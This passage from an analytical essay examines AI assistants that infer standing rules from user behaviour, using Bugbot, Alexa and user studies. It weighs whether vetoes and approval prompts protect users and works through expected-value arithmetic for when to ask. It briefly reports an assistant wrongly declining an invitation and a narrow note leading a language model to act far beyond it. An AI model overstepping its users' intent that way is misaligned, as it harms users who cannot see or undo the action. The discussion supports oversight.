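Fortune (2025) quotes Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, as saying that Alexa could ultimately order groceries ahead of time for people who buy them often enough. An unwanted delivery is a much worse mistake than a light that goes off too early, so by Horvitz's calculation, Alexa would need either to be far more confident about groceries than about lights, or to ask before each order.

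### Does a veto make wrong rules harmless?

If users can veto any rule, inferring the right one may matter less. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, study a similar case. Before each of the user's actions, the assistant offers a step meant to help. The user always recognises and uses good help, and bad help does no harm. They prove that under these assumptions, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does almost as well as one that knows the user's goal. On average, the help it fails to give is at most the entropy of the possible goals. For example, if the user may be looking for any of eight equally likely folders, the assistant misses at most three useful steps on average.

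The assumption is reasonable for shortcuts to folders, which users can simply ignore, but not for a refusal that has already gone to a client. For an inferred rule, the argument needs four premises:

1. The user sees the rule.
2. The user understands it.
3. The user foresees the cases it will cover.
4. The veto lasts.

Any harm before the veto must also be reversible.

Users often don't see a rule even when they could inspect it. After Cursor reorganised its menus, Yann_Baelli reported in *BugBot's Learned Rules disapeared?* that the learned rules were missing, and a reply explained that they had moved to another page. That is a single complaint, but most of the students who used APE also forgot about its suggestion window within minutes. Monteiro and colleagues showed people the inferences during a paid 90-minute session, so their study can tell us how people react to such a list, but not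 how often they would open one unprompted.

The same study gives some support to the second premise. Its 18 participants, all regular ChatGPT users, judged 77% of 215 inferences about themselves to be accurate. They could also explain what was wrong with other inferences. One woman noticed that the tool had inferred a habit from a single request and wanted to correct it.

But users can recognise an inference as true without approving an action based on it. Participants considered 23 of the 166 accurate inferences of little use to the system. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average comfort was 3.75 with ChatGPT's provider using an inference to improve conversations, and 2.34 with outside tools using it to act for them. About half found the idea of such tools too abstract to distinguish from advertising, and participants had little idea what an assistant might do with an inference. They were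 mostly young and familiar with AI, so other users may find these uses even harder to imagine. The inferences were also descriptions of people rather than standing instructions.

The third premise is the weakest. Eager's users could see the next step but not the last one, and a Bugbot user who leaves the path field empty may not realise how much code the rule will affect. Reading the rule carefully isn't always enough either, because even a note that looks narrow can lead a language model to act far outside it, as the permission experiment showed. It helps if the proposal shows a case that the rule would newly cover, but only with the cases the assistant includes.

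Cursor's documentation explains how Bugbot learns rules but doesn't specify whether it can relearn one that a user has deleted. Bugbot can also generate rules from a repository's past activity, which would still contain the evidence for the deleted rule. The rule could therefore return unless Cursor records deletions.

A veto protects users well against visible, reversible mistakes, such as a light that turns off too early, but much less well against hidden ones, such as an invitation the assistant wrongly declined.

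### Approvals that users don't read

Asking users to approve every action could keep them from missing one, and some of Monteiro and colleagues' participants wanted this for outside tools, at least at first. Citing earlier research on permissions for personal devices, Monteiro and colleagues warn that constant requests could become too great a burden, though they did not measure this themselves. Tired users may approve requests without reading them. Users can also skip checks for reasons other than fatigue. Three of Eager's seven users handed over control when they first encountered the program, before checking its predictions.

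Horvitz's calculation shows how much this matters. It assumes that the user always answers correctly. Suppose instead that they approve a share e of the wrong proposals. The value of asking then falls to

p × b − a − (1 − p) × e × c.

After five refusals, p is 6/7. With a benefit of 1, a penalty of 0.5 for asking and a penalty of 20 for an error, asking a careful user is worth about 0.36. If the user approves one wrong proposal in eight, the value drops to 0. If they approve half, it is about −1.07, so the assistant would do better to leave the invitation alone.

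If the penalty for an error were 2, asking would still be slightly better than doing nothing, even if the user approved everything unread, but acting without asking would be best. An assistant can therefore skip most questions about low-stakes, reversible actions. With fewer questions to answer, the user has more reason to read the ones about clients or payments.
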